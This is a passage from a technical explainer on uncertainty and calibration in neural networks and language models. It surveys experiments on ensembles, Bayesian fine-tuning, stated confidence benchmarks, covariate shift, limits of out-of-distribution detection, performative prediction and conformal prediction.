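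This is consistent with the proof by Foong and colleagues. Between −1.5 and 1.5 the curve is nearly flat compared with the noise, and a straight line across the gap stays within 1.3 of it. Narrow error bars happened to be right, but a bump in the middle of the gap would have made them wrong. Walker and colleagues could tell that they were right only because they had test outcomes there, and the tests can't check error bars in a region without such outcomes.

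Chemists and engineers call the range of inputs where a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) wanted to find this range for models that predict vaccine yields. In *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, they compared eight measures, including distance to the nearest training examples and disagreement within an ensemble, on five public datasets. They reported the best results for the spread of a Bayesian network's predictions over 1,000 runs, even though they fitted the network with variational inference. But they judged this by whether larger errors came with larger spreads on each dataset's own test set, so the result is weak evidence about inputs unlike any in the dataset.

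### Agreement and the training procedure

All these error bars measure how much the predictions of plausible networks differ, given the ratings and the engineer's training procedure. Suppose the raters consistently prefer confident replies, including wrong ones. Every network in an ensemble will learn that preference, and they will all give a confident wrong reply similarly high scores. This agreement shows that the training procedure reliably leads to such a score, but not that the procedure captures what the developer meant by a good reply.

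Suppose there are two equally reasonable sets of instructions for the raters. Networks trained on ratings collected under the first set score a reply 0.8 ± 0.05, and networks trained on ratings collected under the second score it 0.2 ± 0.05. If each set is equally likely to be right, the total variance is 0.05² + 0.3², which gives a standard deviation of about 0.30. An ensemble trained only on the first set would have a standard deviation of 0.05. Collecting more ratings under the same instructions would shrink the 0.05 but not the 0.3.

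A developer can account for some of this doubt by training networks with different instructions, raters and architectures. But this covers only the alternatives someone thought to try, and the developer must decide how much weight to give each. Measurements would settle which procedure was right for a quantity such as the length of a reply. But people may disagree about the right rating for a reply's quality, so held-out ratings can test how well a network predicts the raters but not whether the raters were asked the right question.

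## Which methods give useful uncertainty in experiments?

Researchers usually compare uncertainty methods by training each one on the same data and scoring it on two test sets. One comes from the same source as the training data. The other is shifted, and might contain blurred photographs, recordings from another laboratory or questions on another subject. The scores measure different things, so a method can do well on one score and badly on another.

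Calibration scores compare predicted probabilities with outcomes. Besides ECE and the Brier score, many experiments use the log score, which is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Exponentiating the log score gives the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 90% on one input and 40% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. ECE and the Brier score are also averages over a test set, so bad probabilities on a few rare inputs hardly affect them.

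Detection scores measure whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs. The usual score is AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A high AUROC doesn't show that the model is wrong on the unfamiliar inputs, or that its uncertainty would rise on other kinds of unfamiliar inputs.

Abstention scores measure a model's error rate on the cases that remain after it declines the ones it is most uncertain about. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages that error rate over every possible share of cases answered, and lower is better. AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its uncertainty ranks errors above correct answers. A model that errs on 5% of cases and has random uncertainty gets an AURC of 0.05, the same as a model that errs on 30% of cases but is more uncertain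 about every error than about any correct answer.

Two older experiments shaped expectations in this field. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on increasingly corrupted images. According to Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew, and ensembles were among the most robust methods. In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posteriors of networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which took far more computation than is practical in normal use. This approximated the posterior more closely but did not make the networks more robust to shift, perhaps because shifted inputs can activate weights that the training data left undetermined. Methods that closely approximate exact Bayesian inference therefore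 still need to be tested on shifted data.

### Six classifiers with known answers

Real data usually provide one label per input but not the true probability of each class. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, therefore used synthetic data. Each input is a point on a plane, and only its distance from the centre carries information about its class. The two classes lie on average 10 and 18 units from the centre in dataset A, and 6 and 12 units in dataset B. The classes overlap, so even a perfect classifier could not classify many points with certainty, but a formula gives the correct probability at every point.

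Four of the six methods used neural networks:

- a plain ensemble
- an ensemble whose loss function encourages its members to disagree
- dropout sampling
- evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a whole distribution over the class probabilities.

The fifth method was a Gaussian process classifier. The sixth was a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the data as a mixture of simple clusters, fits the number of clusters to the data, and computes class probabilities using Bayes' rule.

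The training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points. All six methods were fairly well calibrated where most of the data lay, within about 30 units of the centre in dataset A and 20 in dataset B. Grefsrud and colleagues also tested points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units from the centre. Most of the ReLU networks gave one class a probability of nearly 100% there, with almost no estimated uncertainty, as Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts for a single network. Ensembles usually had the same problem because their members were confident in the same class.

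Far from the data, the Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 50% with high uncertainty, however many training points it had. The Dirichlet mixture did the same with little training data, but its probabilities rose towards 100% as the training set grew. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect numerical errors, because the mixture divides extremely small densities by one another in that region.

The more cautious methods were sometimes worse calibrated. In the sparse outer part of dataset B's test set, the networks' probabilities almost matched the true ones, while the Gaussian process and the Dirichlet mixture stayed too close to 50%. In the outer part of dataset A, the networks' probabilities for one class were first too low and then too high. The networks extrapolated with the same confidence in both datasets, but the extrapolation happened to be right only in dataset B.

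Tuning the networks did not reliably fix this. Most ReLU networks that were less extreme far from the data had learned the task badly. Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose outputs have a fixed maximum, sometimes raised the uncertainty without reducing accuracy, but the effect depended on the dataset and the number of training points.

Grefsrud and colleagues also gave both classes identical distributions, so that 50% was the right answer everywhere. Far from the data, the plain ensembles' probabilities varied widely with direction and with the training settings. The Gaussian process stayed near 50%, but its fitted variance shrank almost to zero, so its uncertainty estimates were very low. Only the Dirichlet mixture gave 50% with high uncertainty. The two non-neural methods also had trouble with larger training sets here, and the researchers could test them on at most 2,000 points.

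### Sleeping mice and rats

Natural shifts are usually milder than moving a point 700 units away. Sørensen and colleagues studied natural shifts in sleep scoring, where a classifier labels each four-second window of an electrical recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained the classifier on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice and tested it on 36 recordings from other mice of the same kind. The shifted data were 28 recordings from mice with narcolepsy, 14 from mice in other laboratories and 8 from rats.

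The experiments compared nine approximations to Bayesian averaging on two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. Several explore the weights around one trained solution. SWAG, for example, keeps training a finished network, records its weights as they change, and fits a Gaussian to them. Other methods combine ten networks trained from different random starts. A plain ensemble averages their predictions, and MultiSWAG also fits a SWAG Gaussian around each network.

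The table gives results for U-Sleep, with the log scores converted to typical probabilities assigned to the right sleep stage. The last row is for Spindle, an earlier sleep-scoring system that combines a neural network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another.

| Method | Typical probability, ordinary mice | Typical probability, shifted data | AUROC for detecting shifted recordings | AURC, shifted data |
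|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.054 |
| Temperature scaling | 83% | 63% | 0.71 | 0.054 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 83% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.054 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 81% | 66% | 0.71 | 0.052 |
| SWAG | 87% | 69% | 0.82 | 0.041 |
| Ensemble of ten | 87% | 74% | 0.81 | 0.027 |
| MultiSWAG | 88% | 73% | 0.83 | 0.026 |
| Spindle | 74% | 51% | 0.88 | 0.043 |

The ensemble raised the typical probability by 4 percentage points on ordinary mice and by 12 on the shifted data. Temperature scaling barely helped, so the single network's problem was more than general overconfidence. Last-layer Laplace gave the same results as the single network. One likely reason is that more than three million training windows left almost no uncertainty about the last layer's weights.

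Of the systems in the table, Spindle was the best at detecting shifted recordings but gave the worst probabilities on them. A buyer's choice therefore depends on whether they want an alarm for unfamiliar animals or trustworthy probabilities.

The gains also depended on the network design. With CNN-GRU, the ensemble raised the typical probability on shifted data only from 66% to 71%. MultiSWA averages the weights each network passes through during training instead of fitting a Gaussian to them. It had the best detection score with CNN-GRU, 0.85, but its AURC was 0.055, the same as the single network's.

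Two people had independently scored the recordings from the other laboratories. Uncertainty predicted which windows they disagreed on, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77. Averaging over networks brought no consistent improvement, and separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty didn't help either. For windows with faulty signals, the single U-Sleep network's AUROC was 0.44, so its uncertainty tended to be lower for faulty windows than for sound ones. The best alternative for U-Sleep reached 0.66.

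Training ten networks takes about ten times as much compute as training one. SWAG needs only one training run and gave part of the benefit. Rabanser proposes another method that needs only one run. It saves copies of the network during training and uses the disagreement between their predictions to decide when to abstain.

### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

Training ten copies of a large language model is usually too expensive, so researchers apply Bayesian methods to a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a trained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W₀ has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

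Laplace-LoRA (2024) fits a Gaussian around the trained values of A and B. Later methods build the posterior differently. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every weight in A during fine-tuning. Training-Free Bayesianization adds as much random noise to a finished adapter as possible without losing much accuracy on familiar examples. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise the data with a small number of points.

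Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that the usual tests of these methods are weak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. With so little to learn, the Bayesian method mostly recalibrates answers the model could already give, and temperature scaling was often competitive. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the methods' results also became more similar as the training set grew.

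Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more accurate but its probabilities worse. On Winogrande, it raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but the typical probability the model gave the right answer fell from 19% to 7%. That probability can be so low at 76% accuracy only if the model was extremely confident in some of its wrong answers. Averaging over weights is supposed to reduce this kind of error.

Large shifts remain a problem even with averaging. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results for C-LoRA, an earlier method, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions, the model's ECE was 6.5% on questions of the same kind and between 5% and 8% on two similar sets. On chemistry and physics questions, ECE rose to 26% and 30%, and accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40%. The posterior covers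 only the adapter, so the averaging doesn't account for uncertainty about the billions of frozen weights.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Another approach, which needs no access to the weights, is to ask a language model the same question many times with random sampling, group the answers by meaning, and use the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence. If seven of ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean "Paris", two mean "Rome" and one means "Berlin", the confidence is 70%. A related measure, semantic entropy, is the entropy of the distribution of answers across these groups, here 1.16 bits.

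Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this confidence on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models, and base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, were not reliably calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning on a set of questions, and that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from it would lower the loss, so training should remove the discrepancy if the required change is easy to learn. To make that change from the first word of its answer, the model must already have information about how likely each answer is. It often does when the answer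 is short, but it may not when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written. The researchers prove parts of this argument and support the rest with experiments.

As with repeated runs of the tank classifier, agreement between a model's answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Confidence based on agreement can still be calibrated across many questions, but only if such errors are as rare as the confidence implies.

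### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 15 recent models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each question had four options, so a model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

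Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367, although it was one of the newest. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but scored 0.121 at high. On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that.

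Harder and more open-ended tasks can give very different results. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 62%, and the model settled nine of them, or 10%.

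The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored or the 0.09 for a constant 10%. Its ranking of the problems was more useful. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and only five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, though with nine successes its standard error is about 0.1. The design also favoured overconfidence, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates above 50% will tend to keep those whose chances it has overestimated.

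In both experiments each question has only one outcome, so nobody can say what probability would have been right. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, built three simulated worlds in which the right probability has an exact value. In one of them, a worker AI hides a secret letter in a 16-letter identifier half of the time, at a position that depends on the type of report. An auditor sees the identifier and learns that the secret is one of m letters. If the letter at that position is one of the m, its probability is 1/m if the worker hid the secret there and 1/26 if it is there by chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the worker hid the secret is

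(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26/(26 + m).

With m = 4 this is 87%. If the letter is not one of the m, the probability is zero. The language models are given only labelled examples and have to work out the rule from them.

The other two worlds concern peer review and companies that may default on their debts. Dai and colleagues scored 16 models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected loss in log score from stating a given probability instead of the true one. Stating 99% when the true probability is 86% gives a divergence of 0.25. With 25 labelled examples, GPT-5.6 Terra's probabilities were closest to the true ones in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were closest in the remaining two.

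More examples did not always help. In the peer-review world, going from no examples to 50 reduced the average divergence of Jev, a model built to output probabilities, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Both models improved in the debt world. A Bayesian with the right hypotheses would expect to improve with more examples in every world, so Luna's use of the peer-review examples was far from Bayesian updating.

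Dai and colleagues also tested a common measure of calibration within groups by applying it to the known true probabilities. These probabilities have no real calibration error, but the error estimated from observed labels was positive at every sample size they tried. Small calibration errors on real data may therefore be only sampling noise.

### Does post-training still worsen calibration?

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it on instructions, example answers and human or automatic feedback. Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest that post-training still damages the calibration of sampled answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives related evidence from a simpler task, in which models had to produce random outputs with specified frequencies. The error measure is 0 when the output distribution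 matches the specified one exactly and 1 when the two don't overlap.

In a repeat run on three families of small models, the average error was higher in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, rising from 0.21 to 0.33, from 0.16 to 0.45 and from 0.22 to 0.54. One of these families had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that training can't be the only cause. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the error grew at every stage of post-training.

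The test format may contribute to the overconfidence seen in instruction-tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work tested these models only in the chat format, which makes it hard to separate the effects of training and format.

The damage can also be repaired. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.163. Further training on correct answers and on judgements of its own answers lowered the ECE to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.88. More reinforcement learning on the same material lowered the ECE only to 0.135, with an AUROC of 0.81. The paper attributes this smaller fall to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

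For the open models in these tests, post-training usually still worsens calibration unless developers train for it. The largest commercial models are harder to judge because their developers generally don't release the base versions. Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, scored well on ConfidenceBench, so post-training is compatible with useful stated confidence, at least on short questions. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it outputs.

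### Rankings that change with the data

Across the experiments, methods tend to differ more on shifted inputs than on familiar ones. Averaging separately trained networks usually helps under moderate natural shifts, while temperature scaling helps mainly on familiar data. Confidence is often better for ranking cases than for estimating their probabilities. Otherwise, how the methods rank depends on the dataset, the amount of training data and the score used to compare them.

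Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured how much the rankings of methods change when training data are scarce. They compared six methods on five regression datasets. For each training size between 30 and 500 examples, they drew 50 different training sets, retrained every method on each one, and scored it on a fixed test set. Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score, measures the distance between the whole predicted distribution and the actual outcome. They then used a hierarchical Bayesian model of the 50 results to estimate the probability that one method's true average score was better than another's.

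The table shows the probability that dropout sampling is better than an ensemble. The smaller datasets had too few examples for the largest training sizes.

| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
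| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

The ensemble is clearly better than dropout on the yacht dataset and clearly worse on the robot arm dataset. On the buildings dataset, dropout is better with 50 examples and the ensemble is better with 200. None of these datasets involves distribution shift, so the changes in which method is better come only from the task and the amount of data.

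A single experiment can rank two methods wrongly even when one is better on average. With 50 synthetic examples, dropout's average score was 0.192 and the ensemble's was 0.206, where lower is better. Zhan and colleagues were practically certain that dropout was better on average, but it would beat the ensemble in only 72% of new experiments that each used one fresh training set.

The ranking of methods also depends on the use, even on large datasets. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When the classifier could abstain on doubtful images, an ordinary single network was hard to beat. Ensembles were clearly better than the single network at detecting images very different from the training images. Evidential methods did worse than the single network at abstaining and were among the worst at detection.

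Hofman and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose which examples people should label. On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network trained on the examples where its two highest class probabilities were closest, and most methods failed to beat an ordinary network trained on random examples. On CIFAR-10 photographs, ensembles did better, but mostly because they were more accurate classifiers. Even when trained on random examples, they matched the ordinary network trained on examples selected using its own uncertainty.

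## What happens when inputs are not independent draws from one distribution?

The i.i.d. assumption can fail in several ways. Training examples may be copies of one another, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples. The inputs may change after deployment, as they did when Sørensen and colleagues tested a mouse sleep classifier on rats. People may also change what they give a model once they learn how it works. A method that handles one of these problems may not help with another.

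### Copies counted as new evidence

Multiplying the likelihoods of all the training examples in Bayes' rule is correct only if their labels are independent given the inputs and the hypothesis. Suppose hypotheses A and B start out equally probable, and an observation is three times as probable under A as under B. Seeing it once raises the probability of A to 75%.

Suppose the dataset contains five copies of that observation, and the software treats them as independent. It multiplies five 3s to get a likelihood ratio of 243, and puts the probability of A at 99.6%. But once the first copy is in the dataset, the other four are certain to be there under either hypothesis, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the correct ratio is still 3. Over many such datasets, the software would state 99.6% and be right 75% of the time.

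Copies also shrink error bars. In the one-weight regression example, a hundred independent ratings reduced the posterior standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.01. A hundred copies of one rating, treated as independent, would also give 0.01, but the resulting 95% interval would contain the right weight only about 16% of the time.

Repeated inputs can still add evidence if the errors in their labels are independent. Five people who label the same photograph and make their mistakes independently provide five pieces of evidence, but one person's label provides only one, even if a script duplicates the file.

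When every example appears exactly five times, treating the copies as independent turns a likelihood ratio of 3 into 243. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/5 corrects this. Real datasets mix exact duplicates with examples that are only partly related, such as neighbouring frames of one video or ratings by the same tired rater. A more general remedy is to give each source its own unknown error, shared by all its examples, and infer those errors together with the other unknowns. Treating related examples as independent also makes test results look too precise when many test items come from one source.

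### A change in the inputs alone

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In principle, it does no harm to a Bayesian with the right model. The posterior is

P(w | data) ∝ P(w) × Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

and the frequency of the inputs appears nowhere in it. If the prior and the likelihood are correct, the posterior predictive probability for an input x is correct given the data, whether x is common or rare. Sunny American tanks can go from none of the photographs in training to half of them in use, and the probabilities remain valid. The one condition is that whoever picks the new inputs knows no more about the right weights than the training data reveal.

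This calibration holds across many problems drawn from the prior, but a buyer has only one. As in the earlier example of a model with a hidden flaw, a forecast of 50% for every sunny American tank will be far too high or far too low until somebody supplies a label.

Bayesian neural networks often do worse than ordinary ones under covariate shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary networks with Bayesian ones sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and the ordinary one 69%, although the Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate on clean photographs. A Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits did no better than random guessing when the images were brighter or foggy, while an ensemble stayed above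 90% accuracy.

For example, the corner pixels in the digit training images are always black, which is stored as zero. Zero times any weight is zero, so the training data don't affect a corner pixel's weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each network drawn from the posterior therefore has a random weight there. If noise lightens the corner, each network multiplies the noise by its random weight and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weight to zero, so noise in the corner doesn't affect the ordinary network.

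The problem with black pixels also arises for any other direction in which the training inputs don't vary. If two pixels always have the same brightness, for example, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. Izmailov and colleagues prove this general version and extend it to the small image patches that convolutional networks use. As the theory predicts, noise along the 50 directions in which the digits vary least hurt the Bayesian average and barely affected the ordinary network. When the noise was along the 50 directions in which the digits vary most, the two did about equally well.

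Averaging over an undetermined weight protected the tank classifier from the attack on its third feature because positive and negative weights cancelled in the mean logit, but they don't cancel inside a ReLU. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives an input of −1, so it outputs 0. If an unfamiliar pixel of brightness 3 then feeds into it through a weight with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's input still averages −1, but with a standard deviation of 3, and its output averages 0.76. So the prediction shifts and also becomes less certain. Ensembles largely avoid this because each member is an ordinarily trained network, which is consistent with their good results on the shifted sleep recordings.

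The problem is the prior, under which a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a central one. Izmailov and colleagues tried a prior whose variance in each direction is proportional to how much the training inputs vary in that direction, plus a small constant. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on most of the shifts, but they still did worse than an ordinary network on photographs with altered contrast.

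Such a prior assumes that whatever never varied in training doesn't matter. Suppose the prior variance for the tank classifier's third feature is lowered from 4 to 0.01. If that feature has a value of 4 in an unfamiliar photograph, the probability of "Soviet" stays at 97%, whereas it would fall to 77% under the original prior. The classifier should stay that confident if the feature is only a speck on the lens, but not if it is a disguise.

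### A prior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* that a new input doesn't change the usual posterior over weights. Predictions can still be more uncertain for some inputs than for others, but only as far as the original prior allows. Their method, VIDS, therefore lets the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs.

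For yes-or-no labels, the new prior multiplies together a factor p(1 − p) for each input, where p is the probability that a given set of weights assigns to "yes". The factor is 0.25 at 50% and 0.02 at 98%, so it favours weights that give probabilities near 50%. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible after training, and they give a new input 98% and 60%. The usual prediction is their average, 79%. With the extra factor for the new input, the set that gives 60% counts for most of the average, and the prediction falls to 63%. If all the plausible weights give the input the same probability, the factor doesn't change the prediction.

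Slavutsky and Blei argue that this is better than raising uncertainty with distance from the training data, because distance doesn't always matter. A logistic regression trained only near its decision boundary will extrapolate well to extreme inputs, but one trained only at the extremes can misclassify inputs in between, because its training data don't show where the boundary lies.

The exact posterior is too slow to calculate, so a second network learns to output an approximate one for each new input. This network trains without data from the shifted distribution, using many small random samples of the training set, which differ from the full set by chance. The paper proves that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the inputs in use, as long as those kinds of input also occur in the training set.

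In a simulation with the middle of the input range missing from the training data, VIDS had the lowest calibration error of four methods, and its uncertainty was highest in the gap. It also had the highest accuracy in six experiments on corrupted photographs and on faces, and the lowest or nearly the lowest error on three regression datasets. These real-data results measure accuracy, not calibration. The rival methods were all distance-based too, so the experiments don't show whether VIDS beats an ensemble.

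### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer could leave the model's predictions unchanged and add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. *GradPCA* (2025) gives a short proof that no detector works against every kind of unfamiliar input. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs. If the unfamiliar inputs all come from the region it accepts, it misses every one. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, its overall error rate is then 52.5%, compared with an expected 50% for random guessing.

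That proof fixes the detector first and then picks inputs to defeat it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether an algorithm that learns a detector from familiar examples alone could do better. The algorithm succeeds if its error approaches the lowest that its class of detectors allows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. They prove that this is impossible if the pairs are unrestricted and the class contains at least two different detectors. Where the two distributions overlap, the best way to classify an input depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that.

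Detection can remain impossible even when the distributions never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this under three conditions:

- the class has a finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs it can label in every possible way
- for every input, some detector in the class flags it
- there is no limit on how many inputs a detector may accept.

For fully connected networks, they find that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for that to help in practice.

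*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that lifting the restrictions on the class and the sample size doesn't remove the problem. Unfamiliar inputs can still fall between the familiar examples, no matter how many examples the learner has. Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every point in the familiar region. The learner then accepts an input only if it lies within τ of some training example. This rule never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if the distributions don't overlap and the density of one of them can't change too abruptly.

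Covering the region of familiar inputs can take an enormous amount of data. Suppose familiar inputs have 20 features between 0 and 1, and the learner accepts any input within 0.1 of an example on every feature. Each example covers at most 0.2²⁰ of the space, so covering the whole space takes at least 5²⁰ examples, or about 95 trillion. Real inputs usually occupy a much smaller part of the space, which may be why detectors do well on standard benchmarks.

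### Inputs that react to the model

Besides the disguised tanks, Taylor and colleagues mention spammers, who rewrite their messages to get past a filter. In both cases the right answer for a given set of features changes, as well as the distribution of inputs, so neither is covariate shift.

Suppose a spam filter's training data contain 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. The word "prize" appears in 450 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The filter therefore gives messages with the word a 90% chance of being spam and messages without it a 10% chance, and both forecasts are calibrated. The spammers then notice that their messages aren't arriving and remove the word from 400 of the 450 that contain it. Now half of the messages with the word are spam, and so are half of those without it, so both forecasts are wrong by 40 percentage points.

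Retraining doesn't necessarily help. The new filter gives messages containing the word a 50% probability of being spam and stops blocking them, so the spammers start using the word again and the true share of spam among those messages returns to 90%. If the spammers' use of the word falls linearly as the forecast rises from 50% to 90%, retraining alternates between those two forecasts forever. A forecast of about 78% would match the frequency it produces. The filter would then be calibrated, but it would give messages without the word a 42% probability of being spam, so it would be much worse at telling spam from legitimate mail than the original seemed to be.

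*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies forecasts that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. In its example, a bank predicts whether borrowers will default. If the bank charges risky borrowers more interest, the higher payments can make default more likely, and the forecasts then aren't calibrated to the outcomes that follow from using them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) represents this effect with a function D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The aim is to find a model that does well on its own D(θ), which can't be determined from old data alone.

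Disguised tanks are a harder case. If Soviet tanks are given an American outline, the old photographs all support the wrong label, and collecting more of them only makes the classifier more confident in that label. A KWIK learner still works when an enemy chooses which photographs it sees, but not when the enemy changes which label goes with the features it uses.

### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, uses a model's past errors to build a set of plausible answers for each new input. It needs neither a prior nor a correct statistical model. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version, which keeps some labelled examples out of training.

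Suppose the network that predicts how people will rate a reply had errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6 on nine held-out replies. We want intervals that contain the actual rating 80% of the time. With n held-out errors, each interval extends on either side of the prediction by the kth smallest error, where k is 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here k = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 0.9. If the network predicts 0.5 for a new reply, the interval runs from −0.4 to 1.4.

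If the new reply and the nine held-out replies are exchangeable, every ordering of their ten errors is equally likely, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 (assuming no ties). The interval misses only if the new error is larger than the eighth smallest held-out error, so that its rank is 9 or 10. This has probability 2/10, so the coverage is exactly 80%. In general the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least the target because k was rounded up.

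The proof holds even if the network is bad, but a bad network has larger errors and therefore wider intervals. A higher coverage target also widens the intervals. Here, 90% coverage requires the largest error, 1.6, while 95% would require the tenth smallest error. There are only nine, so the interval would be infinite.

Averages of several i.i.d. distributions are also exchangeable (*A tutorial on conformal prediction*, 2007). The intervals are therefore still valid for the model that may have a hidden flaw, because the flaw would affect both the held-out uses and the new one.

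The coverage is an average over inputs, so it can be right overall and wrong for every language, like the constant forecaster's 90%. A developer can calibrate separately for each language or other group, but only if someone has thought of that group and it has enough held-out examples.

The 80% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets. The coverage that a particular set gives on future replies varies around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for a set of nine replies and about 1.3 points for a set of 999.

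For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability it gives to the right label, and the prediction set contains every label that scores below the threshold. An ambiguous photograph should get both "Soviet" and "American". But if the held-out photographs come from the same archive as the training set, the brightness rule makes almost no errors on them, so the threshold is very strict. A photograph of an American tank in sunlight then gets a set containing only "Soviet". The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to this photograph, which isn't exchangeable with the archive.

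### How coverage is lost

Barber and colleagues show how much coverage a departure from exchangeability can cost. Their bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For independent examples,

coverage ≥ target − 2 Σ vᵢdᵢ,

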